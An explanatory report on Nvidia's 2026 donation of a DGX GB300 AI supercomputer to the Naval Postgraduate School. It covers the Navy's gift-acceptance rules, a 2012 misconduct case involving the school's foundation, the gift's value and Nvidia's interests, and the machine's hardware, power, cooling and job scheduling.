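# Nvidia's donation of a DGX GB300 supercomputer to the US Naval Postgraduate School

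## What Nvidia gave, to whom and when

The chip company Nvidia donated a DGX GB300, a rack-sized computer for building and running artificial intelligence, to the NPS Foundation, a private nonprofit that supports the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) but is legally separate from it. The Foundation installed the machine on the campus of NPS, a US Navy command in Monterey, California, that provides graduate education to officers and defense civilians. The school commissioned the computer on 22 July 2026. Its press release, *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026), describes it as the first DGX GB300 in the US military.

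Four people cut the ribbon: Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive; Adm. Samuel Paparo, head of US Pacific Command and an NPS graduate; retired Vice Adm. Ann Rondeau, the school's president; and Hank Plain, who chairs the Foundation's board. Huang signed the machine's outer panel and heard a Marine major explain a research poster. Huang and Paparo later took questions in a campus discussion that Rondeau moderated.

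Each of them had a somewhat different idea of what the machine was for. Huang called AI "a backbone of America's defense" and wanted service members to train on the computer and build with it. Paparo told the students that many of them would command in settings where response times shrink, and that the advantage would go to leaders who use AI to decide faster while adding the judgment that machines lack. Rondeau argued that lasting advantage has never come from technology alone, so the school's job is to prepare the people who use it. Capt. Michael Owen, who leads the school's AI Task Force, wanted officers who understand such systems well enough to evaluate their limits.

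The July news gave a more civilian picture of the machine's uses than the school's own web page does. The press release lists weather modeling, ocean and operations research, cybersecurity, disaster resilience and response planning, and Nextgov's *Naval Postgraduate School launches AI supercomputer in first for military* repeated that list almost unchanged. The school's page, *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, adds adapting language models for naval planning, intelligence and operations, training groups of AI agents for fleet tactics, and scenario training in which a red and a blue team learn by playing against each other.

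Nvidia also has an interest in the donation. The Next Web's *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* (2026) explains that the officers who study at NPS are future customers who will one day write the military's requirements.

### The school and its earlier computers

NPS was founded in 1909 and has been in Monterey for the last 75 years. Nvidia says the school has more than 1,500 resident students and 600 faculty. It awards master's and doctoral degrees like a civilian university, but it is a military command and teaches only for national defense. Most students are mid-career officers who arrive with operational experience, some of it in combat, and return to more senior posts in the Navy, the Marine Corps, the other services or an allied military. The base also houses the Fleet Numerical Meteorology and Oceanography Center (Military Times, *Military's largest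 supercomputer is now live at Navy base*, 2026), which helps explain why weather comes up so often in the plans.

The school acquired its first electronic digital computer in 1953. In 1960 it received serial number 1 of the CDC 1604, which Seymour Cray designed for Control Data Corporation. NPS calls it the world's first all-solid-state supercomputer, meaning it used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. The school used it for numerical weather prediction, ocean forecasting and the analysis of fleet operations, all of which are listed again for 2026. The school was also one of the first nodes of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Gary Kildall was a professor there when he wrote an early disk operating system for microcomputers.

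### What kind of machine it is

A DGX GB300 contains 72 graphics processing units (GPUs) and 36 central processing units (CPUs). CPUs handle general work and tasks whose steps must happen in order. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which suits AI because a model consists largely of a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, that the computer multiplies with the user's input. Most of these multiplications are independent of each other, so thousands of small circuits can do them at the same time.

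Manufacturers give the speed of such machines in petaflops (PFLOPS). One PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations per second on non-whole numbers. The figure means little without the number format, which is how many bits store each number. Four bits (FP4) can distinguish 2⁴ = 16 values, eight bits (FP8) 256, and 64 bits (FP64), the traditional format for scientific simulation, about 18 billion billion. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need less circuitry, so the same chip can process more of them per second. Language models can work at much lower precision than many physics calculations require.

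The machine's quoted speed depends heavily on the numerical precision used. NPS lists 1,080 PFLOPS for four-bit arithmetic (FP4) and 360 for eight-bit (FP8). These rise to 1,440 and 720 for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip saves time by skipping zeros in a model that has them in the right places. Vertiv, which supplied the racks, power and cooling, is quoting the FP4 speed when it advertises "more than 1,000 petaflops" in *Redefining national defense with AI*. The school's specifications include no figure for 64-bit arithmetic (FP64).

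Training sets an AI model's parameters from data. The model makes a prediction, and a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this many times. Running the finished model is called inference. Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing than answering one question with it, so many organizations start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that they can adapt to many tasks. They often adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of data.

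When Nvidia announced the gift, retired Col. Randolph Pugh, then head of the AI Task Force, told Nvidia that the machine should support training and inference for "our own NPS GPT". This language model would run on the school's premises, which Pugh valued for the added privacy.

The plans also include digital twins, which are computer models of particular objects or places, updated with measurements of the real ones. One NPS project, led by Prof. Doug Van Bossuyt, aims to build digital twins of microgrids, the small local power networks that can keep a naval base running.

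### From the agreement to the ribbon

Nvidia announced the donation almost nine months before the July headlines that made it sound new, and it was working with the school before then. Collins (2026), in *Our nation depends on our men and women who fight*, reported for TechRadar that Nvidia "donates" the computer, and The Next Web also used the present tense.

The donation began with a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share research work. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Postgraduate School Leverages AI and Simulation Technologies to Drive Innovation* (2024), released on 3 December, says that Rondeau and an Nvidia vice president, Ned Finkle, signed it "last month", meaning November, at the company's headquarters in Santa Clara. The Foundation later dated the signing to December, probably because the announcement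 came then. The Navy's release is the better evidence because it was written at the time.

That release announced joint research, teaching and talks. The first project would be a tool for simulation and mission planning, and the release did not mention a supercomputer. It said the partnership grew out of existing working relationships in modeling and simulation. Owen, however, told Military Times in 2026 that both the agreement and the machine started with an interest Huang had expressed. Both accounts can be true, since staff may have known each other before Huang took an interest.

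In 2025 the school opened an Nvidia AI Technology Center for research and teaching, one of the first two that the company designated in the United States. By June, according to the NPS Foundation (2025), Nvidia had contributed course materials, on-site engineers, and access to Omniverse, its platform for building detailed 3D simulations. Dell Technologies and Sterling Computers had supplied hardware and storage. The school therefore already had Nvidia equipment before the DGX GB300 arrived, and "first in the military" applies only to this model. MeriTalk reported that students who needed more computing power than their own computers had could already use Dell clusters with four Nvidia L40S GPUs each. The new machine has eighteen times as many GPUs as one of those clusters, and they are newer and faster.

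Nvidia announced the donation on 28 October 2025 during its GTC conference in Washington, according to the NPS Foundation's *Naval Postgraduate School and NVIDIA GTC DC 2025 Recap* (2025). The company wrote that it had "granted" the system, which would soon be operational. But according to another Foundation page, *Accelerating AI at NPS*, Nvidia would deliver the machine "upon acceptance by the Secretary of the Navy". The Foundation expected it to be fully installed and running by the end of 2025.

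The ceremony came nearly seven months after that target. None of the accounts from Nvidia, NPS, the Foundation or Vertiv gives a delivery date or a reason for the delay. The Secretary's acceptance may have taken longer than the Foundation hoped, or the building work may have. Vertiv writes that the school's computer room dated from an earlier era of computing, and that the installers had to upgrade it for liquid cooling and a much denser electrical load, and anchor the equipment against earthquakes. Vertiv gives no dates for this work and does not say it caused the delay.

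The school said that help from private companies let it "rapidly field" the computer, which is also hard to judge without a delivery date. Nine months from announcement to operation may well be quick for a military institution that had to rebuild a room, but it was slower than the Foundation had said it would be.

### What is public and what is not

Nvidia gave the school one DGX GB300 unit, which has 72 GPUs in a single rack, with two further racks of supporting equipment beside it. The school's press release and web page give this size, but on the day of the ceremony Nellis reported for Reuters that Nvidia and NPS "did not disclose the size of the system". The Reuters story describes the ceremony as still to come, so it was probably written before the details were out. Customers can combine DGX GB300 units into far larger installations, so "a system based on GB300 servers" could have meant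 many racks.

The value of the gift is unknown. The Next Web mentions an estimate of roughly $15 million, which neither Nvidia nor the school has confirmed. Vertiv and two data-storage companies, DDN and VAST Data, also contributed equipment and expertise, but the school does not say how much their contributions were worth.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia gave money along with the hardware, as no published figure shows that it did. The school says that Nvidia donated the computer to the Foundation, "which installed it at NPS along with funding for research projects". Monterey County Now's *NPS NVIDIA partnership* took this to mean that Nvidia had donated the research funding, but the sentence's grammar and the Foundation's own records suggest that the Foundation provided it. In June 2025 the Foundation said that it had committed $5 million so far to operating, maintaining and applying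 the hardware that the school then had. *Accelerating AI at NPS* mentions "up to $2 million" for AI initiatives, including staff, and does not explain how the two sums relate. The Foundation also paid for the Digital Trident AI Challenge, a competition in which seven teams of faculty and students shared $825,000.

The machine has received little news coverage since July. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public figures on how much the school uses it and no published results that depended on it. Vertiv claims an "immediate impact" in an undated article, naming work in maritime command and control, autonomous systems, aviation maintenance, space-based sensing and energy resilience. These areas nearly match the subjects of the Digital Trident projects. MeriTalk reported that the seven teams won their funding in August, which must be August 2025, for one-year research sprints.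 If they kept to that schedule, they had only a few weeks left when Huang and Paparo cut the ribbon, and they did most of their work on other computers unless the school gave them early access to the machine.

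## Accepting a supercomputer as a gift to the Navy

A military department can accept a gift only if a law permits it, because Congress decides what the armed services may spend and gifts could let them get around that limit. For NPS, that law is section 2601 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *General gift funds*. It allows the Secretary of the Navy to accept money or property given for the benefit of a school, hospital, museum or similar institution in the department, and to use it without further approval from Congress.

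### From the offer to the property record

A Pentagon regulation and several Navy instructions give the detailed steps for accepting a gift. The fullest of these is the Department of the Navy's *Acceptance of Gifts* (2009), or SECNAVINST 4001.2J. The Navy has since replaced it with SECNAVINST 4001.2K and may have changed the dollar amounts, but the 2009 procedure agrees with the Pentagon's current regulation where the two overlap.

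The donor first makes a written offer that states any conditions. The Department of Defense's *Operation and Use of General Gift Funds* (2025) forbids personnel to solicit or encourage a gift, and forbids officials to accept one that was solicited or encouraged. It therefore matters who first raised the idea of a computer. Owen's account fits the rule, since it says the idea began with an interest Huang had expressed. But staff who already work with a company will naturally mention what they lack, and that is hard to distinguish from encouraging a gift.

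According to Navy Region Southwest's *Gifts*, an NPS employee who receives a gift offer must send it to the school's president through a line manager, the Staff Judge Advocate (the command's military lawyer) and the executive assistant. If the gift is too large for the president to accept, the school sends a file up the chain of command. Under the 2009 instruction, the file describes the item, its value and intended use, any unusual expense of accepting and using it, and the donor's current and possible future business with the Navy. The school adds a recommendation and a draft acceptance letter.

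Lawyers then look at the donor. The Navy calls anyone who does business with it, or wants to, a "prohibited source". It may still accept a gift from such a donor, but if the gift is worth more than $10,000, its lawyers must first consult ethics officials about any claims, purchases or lawsuits that involve the donor. The 2009 instruction exempts organizations whose stated purpose includes giving the Navy financial support, which would cover the NPS Foundation. But the Pentagon's regulation bars officials from accepting through an intermediary what they could not accept directly, so the lawyers must also review Nvidia.

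The value of a gift determines who decides whether to accept it. The Department of the Navy's *Acceptance of Gifts* (2010) let the NPS president accept gifts of up to $12,000. The Chief of Naval Operations and two other senior officers could accept gifts of up to $60,000, and anything above that went to the Under Secretary of the Navy. The Chief of Naval Operations has since replaced that instruction, but a computer worth millions is so far above the old $60,000 limit that a civilian leader of the department almost certainly had to decide, as the Foundation expected.

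A computer that the donor has promised but not yet made available counts as a future gift. The Navy can only acknowledge the offer and tell the donor that it will probably accept. It formally accepts the computer when it is ready to be handed over. Until then, the Navy should avoid taking custody of the computer, and it does not list it in its property records or take responsibility for loss or damage. This explains why the NPS Foundation wrote in 2025 that Nvidia would deliver the machine only once the Secretary had accepted it.

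The Department of Defense requires the office that accepts a gift to file a quarterly report listing every item worth $5,000 or more, with its estimated value, the valuation method, the donor's name, the expected useful life and any conditions. The Pentagon's finance service passes a description of anything above $1 million to the comptroller's office. From time to time, the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also audits gifts made under section 2601 and reports to Congress. If the Navy accepted the DGX GB300, its files should contain an official value for the machine.

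### When the Navy must decline

The Secretary may not accept a gift if its use would break a rule that applies to the program it serves, or if its conditions conflict with the law. The Secretary must also decline a gift if he or she concludes that it would reflect badly on the department's ability to act fairly, or would compromise or appear to compromise the integrity of a program or person.

The Pentagon's regulation adds a broader test of whether accepting a gift is in the department's best interests. Officials must decline a gift if accepting it would create an expectation of favors, appear to endorse the donor's products, or raise a serious question of impropriety because of the donor's business with the department. They must also decline a gift that costs far more to run than it is worth.

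Endorsement is the hardest of these to rule out. The Navy Region Southwest guidance for NPS adds that the school will normally decline a gift if accepting it would appear to endorse the donor or its products, and warns against unwarranted publicity for the donor at the Navy's expense. Nvidia's chief executive came to the ceremony and signed the machine, and the school put the company's name in the headline of its press release. A school can thank a donor and name a computer accurately without recommending it, but most of the publicity was about the product.

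Software licensing is a less obvious difficulty. Under the 2009 instruction, the Navy should accept a copyrighted item from the copyright owner only with a royalty-free license that covers the intended use. The DGX GB300 depends on Nvidia's own software, including Mission Control, which manages the machine. If the license expired while the hardware still worked, the school would have to pay to keep using the machine.

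### The $50,000 that stayed with the Foundation

NPS and its Foundation have broken these rules before, and the school's two top leaders lost their jobs as a result. The fullest account is the Naval Inspector General's *Senior Official Case 201103025; Alleged Mismanagement by VADM Daniel T. Oliver (Ret)* (2012). Oliver, a retired vice admiral, had been president of NPS since 2007.

Much of the Foundation's giving in those years was handled properly. Between 2007 and 2011 it made 30 gifts of money by check, and the school's lawyer kept a record of each. The Navy also accepted 43 gifts of property for the school, ranging from a $20 tie to $250,000 worth of computer network hardware that a private corporation had donated through the Foundation. Nvidia's supercomputer was donated in a similar way.

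In November 2007 the Foundation offered $50,000 for recruiting and retaining faculty. The sum was above Oliver's limit, so he sent the offer to the Director of Navy Staff, who accepted it. The Navy deposited the check in its gift fund and returned the money to an account that the school's comptroller managed. A committee reviewed requests to spend it.

The Foundation planned to give another $50,000 for 2009. But in December 2008, someone at the school asked it for about $10,000 to bring a Nobel laureate to Monterey. The school needed higher approval to pay a speaker more than $2,000, while the Foundation had no such limit. With Oliver's agreement, the Foundation kept the second $50,000 in an account of its own, opened on 1 February 2009. Twelve days later, it paid the laureate $10,000.

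Staff then routinely asked for money from the account, Oliver approved the requests, and the Foundation wrote checks to the employees or to suppliers. Over three years it made 62 payments totaling nearly $48,000, mainly for food, drink and entertainment, but also for travel by job candidates' spouses. No committee reviewed the requests, and the Foundation never offered the money to the Navy. One Foundation official explained the arrangement in an email: "we write the checks (avoids some navy rules)". Investigators also found a smaller account for the president's office and learned that Oliver had asked the Foundation for a gas grill and patio furniture for his official residence.

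Oliver had a clear warning in November 2009, when the Inspector General reported that another retired vice admiral at the school was improperly taking reimbursements from the Foundation. Oliver took action against him by May 2010, but that December Oliver approved another $1,120 from the Foundation's account for faculty dinners. He told investigators that he had not known where the money was, but he had asked the Foundation for the balance by email, and the investigators concluded that his testimony was false and misleading. The practice ended in February 2012, after the school's comptroller learned of it and objected.

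The report also covered the hiring of a vice president for finance. Oliver had let the Foundation's executive director interview candidates for this federal post. When the chosen candidate found the government salary too low, Oliver arranged for a contractor to employ her at $275,000. The investigators called this waste and gross mismanagement. They cleared Oliver of wasteful travel, and the US attorney declined to prosecute any NPS employees.

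In *Navy fires grad school president, citing mismanagement*, a November 2012 article for the Associated Press, Baldor wrote that Navy Secretary Ray Mabus had dismissed Oliver and the provost, Leonard Ferrari, who had also accepted gifts from the Foundation. Mabus named interim leaders and set up a group to carry out the report's recommendations. One was to suspend the school's authority to accept gifts until it had retrained its staff and rewritten its rules. Another was to consider whether the school should have any relationship with the Foundation.

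In 2013, the U.S. Naval Institute published a former naval officer's defense of both men. The former officer conceded that the school had not followed procedures, but argued that the donations were small and their purposes proper, and complained that Mabus had dismissed the men without a fair chance to rebut the findings. The claim about proper purposes is partly true, since most of the money went on hospitality connected with the school's work. But it does not refute the emails, which show people using the Foundation because the Navy would have refused or asked questions.

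The author also wanted Congress to give NPS the same legal freedom to work with donors as the Naval Academy. The Inspector General had some sympathy with this and suggested that the Secretary consider controlled solicitation for the Academy and discuss with the other services whether to lift the Pentagon's general ban on solicitation. The 2025 regulation still contains the ban.

### What would prevent a repeat

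Most of the current safeguards already existed in 2009, including the ban on using foundations as conduits and the ethics check on gifts above $10,000, but the school and the Foundation did not apply them properly. In 2012 the Naval Inspector General found no evidence that either of them checked whether the original donors were doing business with the Navy, and recommended that they start. He also called for a new memorandum of understanding with the Foundation. The Foundation now cites a memorandum with the Department of the Navy.

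A supercomputer is much harder to conceal than a restaurant expense, and its likely value means the decision to accept it will be made well above the school. The related funding from the NPS Foundation looks more like the old problem. The foundation has promised to pay for mentors, research technicians and a program manager, and it funds faculty projects. The Navy's controls apply if the foundation gives that money to the Navy first, but if it pays people or bills directly at the school's request, an auditor would want to know under what authority. Congress amended section 2601 in December 2024, and a secretary may now accept free services from a nonprofit that supports a professional military education institution. If NPS counts as such an institution, the amendment could make lawful some of the help that the 2009 rules would have barred.

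### Who owns the machine

The Foundation's 2025 statement implies that the Navy was going to own the computer, since the Secretary has no need to accept something that someone else will still own. The Naval Postgraduate School has described only the earlier step, in which Nvidia donated the machine to the Foundation, "which installed it at NPS". That wording is consistent with the Foundation either passing the machine on to the Navy or keeping ownership and letting the school use it. The Navy is the more likely owner, but only the letter of acceptance or the school's property record would confirm who owns it.

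Ownership determines who pays when a part fails, who may sell the computer when it is obsolete, and who has final authority over its use. The 2009 instruction treated equipment loans as gifts only for the Naval Academy, whose statute, the U.S. Code's *Gifts, bequests, and loans of property*, explicitly covers loans. NPS would have needed some other authority to borrow a supercomputer.

DVIDS (2026), the military's media service, describes the DGX GB300 as supporting research under the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between NPS and Nvidia. Section 3710a of title 15 allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to joint research, but not money. The outside partner may contribute all of these as well as money, and the two sides can agree in advance on rights to inventions. Nvidia could therefore have provided a computer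 for specified joint projects under the CRADA alone. A gift is more useful to the school, which can also use the machine for teaching and for work unrelated to Nvidia.

The Foundation has a separate partnership intermediary agreement with the school. Under section 3715 of the same title, a nonprofit can help a federal laboratory find and work with small companies, universities and other partners, and the laboratory may pay for that help. The Foundation runs events and competitions in this role.

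Neither agreement is a purchase of equipment. By law, a CRADA cannot be a procurement contract, and under the other agreement the laboratory pays an intermediary for its services as a go-between, not for its partners' products. If NPS wants a second DGX GB300 and Nvidia does not donate it, the school will have to buy it through an ordinary contract, under the usual competition rules.

### What the gift is worth

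The Next Web's estimate of $15 million is the only published figure, and its origin is unclear. It looks high for a single rack. In 2024, analysts at the bank HSBC expected the previous model, the GB200 NVL72, which has the same number of GPUs, to sell for about $3 million. The newer model costs more, and storage, cooling, software and several years of support could add millions, but together these would have to raise the price fivefold to reach $15 million. A figure in the single-digit millions is therefore more plausible for the rack itself.

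Either sum is small for Nvidia. On 17 November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Over a 91-day quarter, that is about $884,000 a minute, so Nvidia takes in $15 million in about 17 minutes and $3 million in less than four. The machine also cost Nvidia less to make than a customer would have paid for it.

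The public saving is harder to calculate because it depends on what the Navy would have done without the gift. The Navy saved the full price if it would have bought the same computer, and less if it would have bought a smaller one or rented time on someone else's machines.

| | Gift | Purchase | Rented cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Needs legal review and a suitable room; here, nine months from announcement to ceremony | Needs a budget, a contract and the same room | Can start within days once a contract and security approval exist |
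| Competition | None; the donor chooses the product | Rival suppliers can bid | Rival suppliers can bid again at each renewal |
| Control | The school sets priorities and keeps data on site, subject to any conditions | The same, without a donor's conditions | The provider runs the hardware, but the school can leave |
| Running costs | Power, repairs and staff | Power, repairs and staff, on top of the price | Mostly included in the hourly fee |

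The choice between buying and renting depends mainly on how busy the computer is. Seventy-two GPUs running day and night for five years provide about 3.15 million GPU-hours. A purchase price of $15 million works out to $4.76 per GPU-hour, and $3 million to 95 cents, excluding electricity and staff. If the GPUs are idle half the time, both figures double. A cloud customer pays mainly for the hours it reserves, so renting suits a school whose demand rises before thesis deadlines and falls between terms, while owning suits one with a long queue of jobs or with data it does not want to send elsewhere.

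A gift removes the purchase price from this sum, so even a half-idle machine looks like a bargain, but the running costs remain. The recipient also doesn't have to show that it needs this much computing, as a buyer would.

### What Nvidia gets from it

Nvidia has commercial reasons to want good relations with the Pentagon. It sells computing hardware to the US military, directly or through other companies. It also needs Washington's permission to sell its best chips abroad. The Commerce Department issues the export licenses, but the Pentagon is among the agencies that review applications. The Next Web's *Nvidia donated a GB300 supercomputer to the Navy* points out that the donated machine uses a generation of chips that the United States forbids Nvidia to sell to Chinese firms, and calls the gift a showcase for the company's military hardware. NPS has no say in export licenses, and there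 is no evidence that Nvidia received or expected a favor in return. The gift rules still cover the appearance of a favor, because actual favors are difficult to prove.

Nvidia's third interest is in what the students learn to use, and the gift probably serves this one best. Programmers often write for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, the company's own software platform. Code written directly in CUDA does not run on a competitor's chips until someone translates it. Similarly, a team that builds its digital twins in Omniverse would have to rebuild parts of them to switch to another platform. Nvidia also supplies course kits. A student who spends two years with these tools will find them the natural choice later, perhaps when writing the requirements for a military purchase.

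Dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, matters less for most AI training than for specialized simulation code, which is harder to move to other chips. Most people who train AI models use general frameworks such as PyTorch, which also run on chips from AMD and other makers, and they can move a model with moderate effort. Many students would have learned CUDA anyway because civilian universities and companies use it so widely, so the donation strengthens a dependence that already existed.

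The Foundation responds to concerns about influence by saying that all gifts of technology and equipment to the school go through it, which it says "ensures transparency with the Department of the Navy". That assurance does not cover the public. Given what happened with the $50,000, a published acceptance letter and valuation would be more convincing.

NPS can also point to more than 40 cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with industry, which show that Nvidia has no exclusive access to the school. They are weaker evidence about computing, because a partner that works on batteries or radios does nothing to balance Nvidia's influence in that field. An agreement that gave the same students access to a competitor's AI chips would do more to offset that influence.

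Nvidia has made similar gifts to civilian universities. In 2020 the University of Florida announced that the company would give it $25 million in hardware, software, training and services for a new AI supercomputer. Nvidia co-founder Chris Malachowsky, a Florida graduate, gave another $25 million, and the university added $20 million of its own. Both Florida and NPS received training along with the hardware, which suggests that Nvidia was following its usual approach to universities when it gave a computer to NPS. Unlike NPS, however, Florida announced the value of the gift and its own share of the cost. NPS graduates are also more likely than Florida's to go on to decide what the Navy buys.

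The NPS Foundation has mentioned plans to expand the school's AI infrastructure, so the school may soon have to decide how to buy a second machine. Other manufacturers can compete if it invites bids based on speed, cost and the programs it needs to run. But if it requires compatibility with the donated rack, Nvidia will have a large advantage, and the gift may help the company win a publicly funded sale.

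## Installing the machine and sharing it among users

### From one chip to a full rack

The DGX GB300 is a tall cabinet of flat metal trays. Eighteen of the trays do the computing, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Each GPU, called Blackwell Ultra, consists of two pieces of silicon that work as one chip and have 208 billion transistors in total. It has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, mounted beside the processor so that it can read 8 terabytes (TB) per second. In *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis counts 278 GB of this as usable. For all 72 GPUs, that comes to the 20 TB that the school lists.

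Nvidia advertises 37 TB of "fast memory", but 17 TB of that belongs to the CPUs. By Nvidia's figures, the CPU memory has about one-fortieth of the total bandwidth of the GPU memory. It can hold data that doesn't fit in the GPU memory, but a program that relies on it will run much more slowly.

Nine more trays contain switches that connect the GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link. Each GPU has 18 links. The previous model, the DGX GB200, has the same layout, and Nvidia's *Hardware* lists two switches per tray, each with 72 ports. Eighteen such switches have exactly enough ports to link every GPU to every switch, so data can pass between any two GPUs through a single switch.

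A GPU can send 900 GB per second this way and receive as much at the same time, but the adapter that connects it to the network outside the rack carries only 100 GB per second.

The difference matters when a model is too large for one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in eight bits each, takes up 1 TB and needs at least four GPUs. In practice it needs more, because the text it is processing also takes up memory. A language model does its calculations in layers, and programmers often give each GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs must combine their partial results before starting the next layer, and they repeat this for every word or piece of a word the model generates. If the links are slow, the GPUs spend much of their time waiting.

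Many users will never have this problem. Nvidia says that one GPU can hold a model of more than 300 billion parameters, which would take up about 150 GB at four bits per parameter. A model of that size can run on one GPU, so the other 71 are mainly useful for serving more people at once.

All 72 GPUs are in one cabinet, so The Next Web describes the machine as a single rack. But the GPUs can do little without the two support cabinets that the Naval Postgraduate School shows beside the main one. For example, Nvidia's standard design for its Mission Control software calls for five separate servers with a different type of processor from the compute trays. The support cabinets probably hold servers like these, along with storage and network equipment.

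### Fitting it into an old computer room

Vertiv also helped install and test the racks, power equipment and cooling it had supplied. Vertiv (2026) lists "installation sequencing" among its services but does not give the sequence. The equipment itself determines much of the order, because nobody can test the computer at full load until the power and cooling both work.

Electricity reaches the machine at 480 volts through an uninterruptible power supply, which evens out the current and covers short outages with stored energy. Two distribution units then carry the power to the racks. Inside the compute rack, power shelves convert it to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it into a metal bar down the back, which the trays plug into. The rack uses a bar because 135 kilowatts (kW) at about 50 volts means a current of 2,700 amperes, which would need an impractical bundle of ordinary cables.

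The computer maker Lenovo sells its own version of the same rack. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows that version with six or eight power shelves of 33 kW each. Vertiv says its cabinets hold up to eight shelves but doesn't say how many the school has. Four shelves can supply 132 kW, almost the full peak, so the school could lose four shelves and still have that much power if it has eight, but only two if it has six.

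Cooling is the bigger change for an old computer room. Lenovo's rack gives off 118 kW into liquid and 18 kW into air, a total of 136 kW, which is close to the school's figure of 135. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a heat exchanger. The heat passes into water in a separate closed loop, which pumps send to the roof to cool. A liter of water absorbs about 42 kilojoules when it warms by 10°C, so removing 118 kW requires nearly three liters per second. Three Vertiv units circulate and condition the coolant between the building's chilled water and the racks. Fans and rear-door coolers handle the heat that goes into the air, which is as much as a dozen household space heaters produce.

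Closed loops reuse the same fluid, so the machine should need little fresh water. But the school does not describe its rooftop equipment, and some rooftop coolers use water by spraying it over the outside of the pipes.

NPS says that the computer operates within its existing power and water capacity, while Vertiv says that the room needed substantial upgrades. These accounts are compatible because a campus can have enough electricity in total and still lack the wiring to deliver it to one cabinet. Vertiv now sells the arrangement as a product. According to *Vertiv simplifies high-density AI infrastructure* (Gibson, 2026), the company promises that factory testing leaves only the connections to the building's power and cooling to be made on site. The installation in Monterey was harder than this suggests, and Vertiv writes that "this was not a simple product deployment".

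The system also leaves little room for growth. Vertiv's *Spotlight* says the system supports up to 142 kW per rack, about 5% more than the donated computer's peak. If a future computer draws much more power, the school may have to rebuild the cooling and power systems again.

VAST Data donated "data management and storage infrastructure", according to Hayes's *Building the AI Foundation for the Next Generation of Public-Sector Missions* (2026). In *Advancing AI for National Security*, DDN similarly describes its contribution as a system for accessing, managing and protecting data. The two companies are competitors, and neither explains how they divided the work or how much data their equipment holds.

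Fast storage matters because GPUs sit idle while they wait for data. A 1 TB model takes about 17 minutes to load at 1 GB per second and ten seconds at 100 GB per second. The compute trays also have their own drives, which hold about 276 TB in total if the GB300 uses the same ones as the GB200. But the GB200 spreads each file over several drives without keeping a spare copy, so users should only keep temporary files there.

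Nvidia fits the machine with 72 network adapters, each running at 800 gigabits per second. Customers with many racks use these adapters to connect the racks. NPS has only one compute rack, so it will probably use most of that capacity for storage or leave it unused. A separate management network lets administrators restart a tray that has crashed.

Testing is the last step of installation. Mission Control has a set of tests for a single rack, and its latest version can also check that the leak detection works. The most informative test is to run all 72 GPUs at full load for hours, because trays that pass individually may still overheat when they run together. NPS has not published any test results.

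### What the electricity costs

The computing parts draw roughly 135 kW at peak. NPS expects average use to be 50 to 80% of that, or 591 to 946 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. That is about as much as 55 to 90 American homes use.

The school has not said what it pays for electricity. At an assumed 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible rate for a large customer in coastal California, the bill would be between $148,000 and $237,000 a year. Each one-cent change in the rate would change the bill by $5,900 to $9,500. These figures exclude the pumps, the rooftop cooling and the two support cabinets, so the true cost is higher.

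At full load, each GPU and its share of the rest of the rack draw almost 1.9 kW, which costs 47 cents an hour at the same rate. If the machine were worth $3 million and ran for five years, the hardware would cost about twice that per GPU per hour.

The school's figure of 50 to 80% is a share of peak power and does not measure how busy the machine will be. GPUs draw power even when idle, and a job waiting for data can occupy a GPU for hours while using little electricity.

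### Leaks and other faults

The coolant runs within centimeters of live electronics, so a leak could damage them. Nvidia's *Base Command Manager Integration with Building Management System* describes how leaks are detected in the GB200. Each tray has leak sensors at the cold plates and the internal pipes. Sensing ropes run along the rack's pipes, and more sensors are placed at the coolant units and the building's pipes.

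The response to a coolant leak depends on where it occurs. If a compute tray leaks, its controller shuts it down after a set delay, and the management software flags it for inspection. If the leak is in the rack itself, the software cuts power to all the trays at once, and the building's control system opens the circuit breakers and closes the coolant valves. A rack leak would shut down all 72 of NPS's GPUs, while a company with hundreds of racks would lose only a small part of its capacity.

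A leaking tray appears on the administrator's screen as "DOWN" with the note "leak:large". A sample log in Nvidia's *Leak Detection* contains four such alarms, all of which cleared after 37 to 108 seconds. Real leaks rarely stop on their own that quickly, so these were more likely tests or sensor errors. Nvidia recommends an on-site inspection even for a false alarm, so the school needs somebody who can get to the machine and knows how to open it.

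Other cooling faults can be harder to notice. Dirt or corrosion can clog the narrow channels in a cold plate. The chips under it then get hotter than their neighbors and slow down to avoid damage. If a pump fails or the building's water is too warm, all the trays heat up together. Users may see no error message, only a job that takes longer than usual. A single hot GPU can cause this, because GPUs working on the same model have to wait for the slowest one.

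Mission Control can restart an interrupted job automatically, but the job can only continue from the last point where the program saved its work. A student whose program never saves could lose a week of work. If a job on all 72 GPUs saves every hour, a crash loses half an hour of work on average, or 36 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour).

### How users share the machine

NPS manages the computer as a shared resource but has not published its rules for allocating time. On most machines of this kind, users submit a job, which is a program with a request for a number of GPUs and a maximum running time. The job waits in a queue until enough GPUs are free. A program called a scheduler then starts the job, and releases the GPUs when it finishes or reaches its time limit.

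The scheduler can run jobs out of order, giving priority to certain groups or to people who have used little time recently. It can also fit a short job into a gap while a large one waits for more GPUs, as long as the short job will finish in time. This works only if users estimate their running times accurately, and many request far more time than they need, just to be safe.

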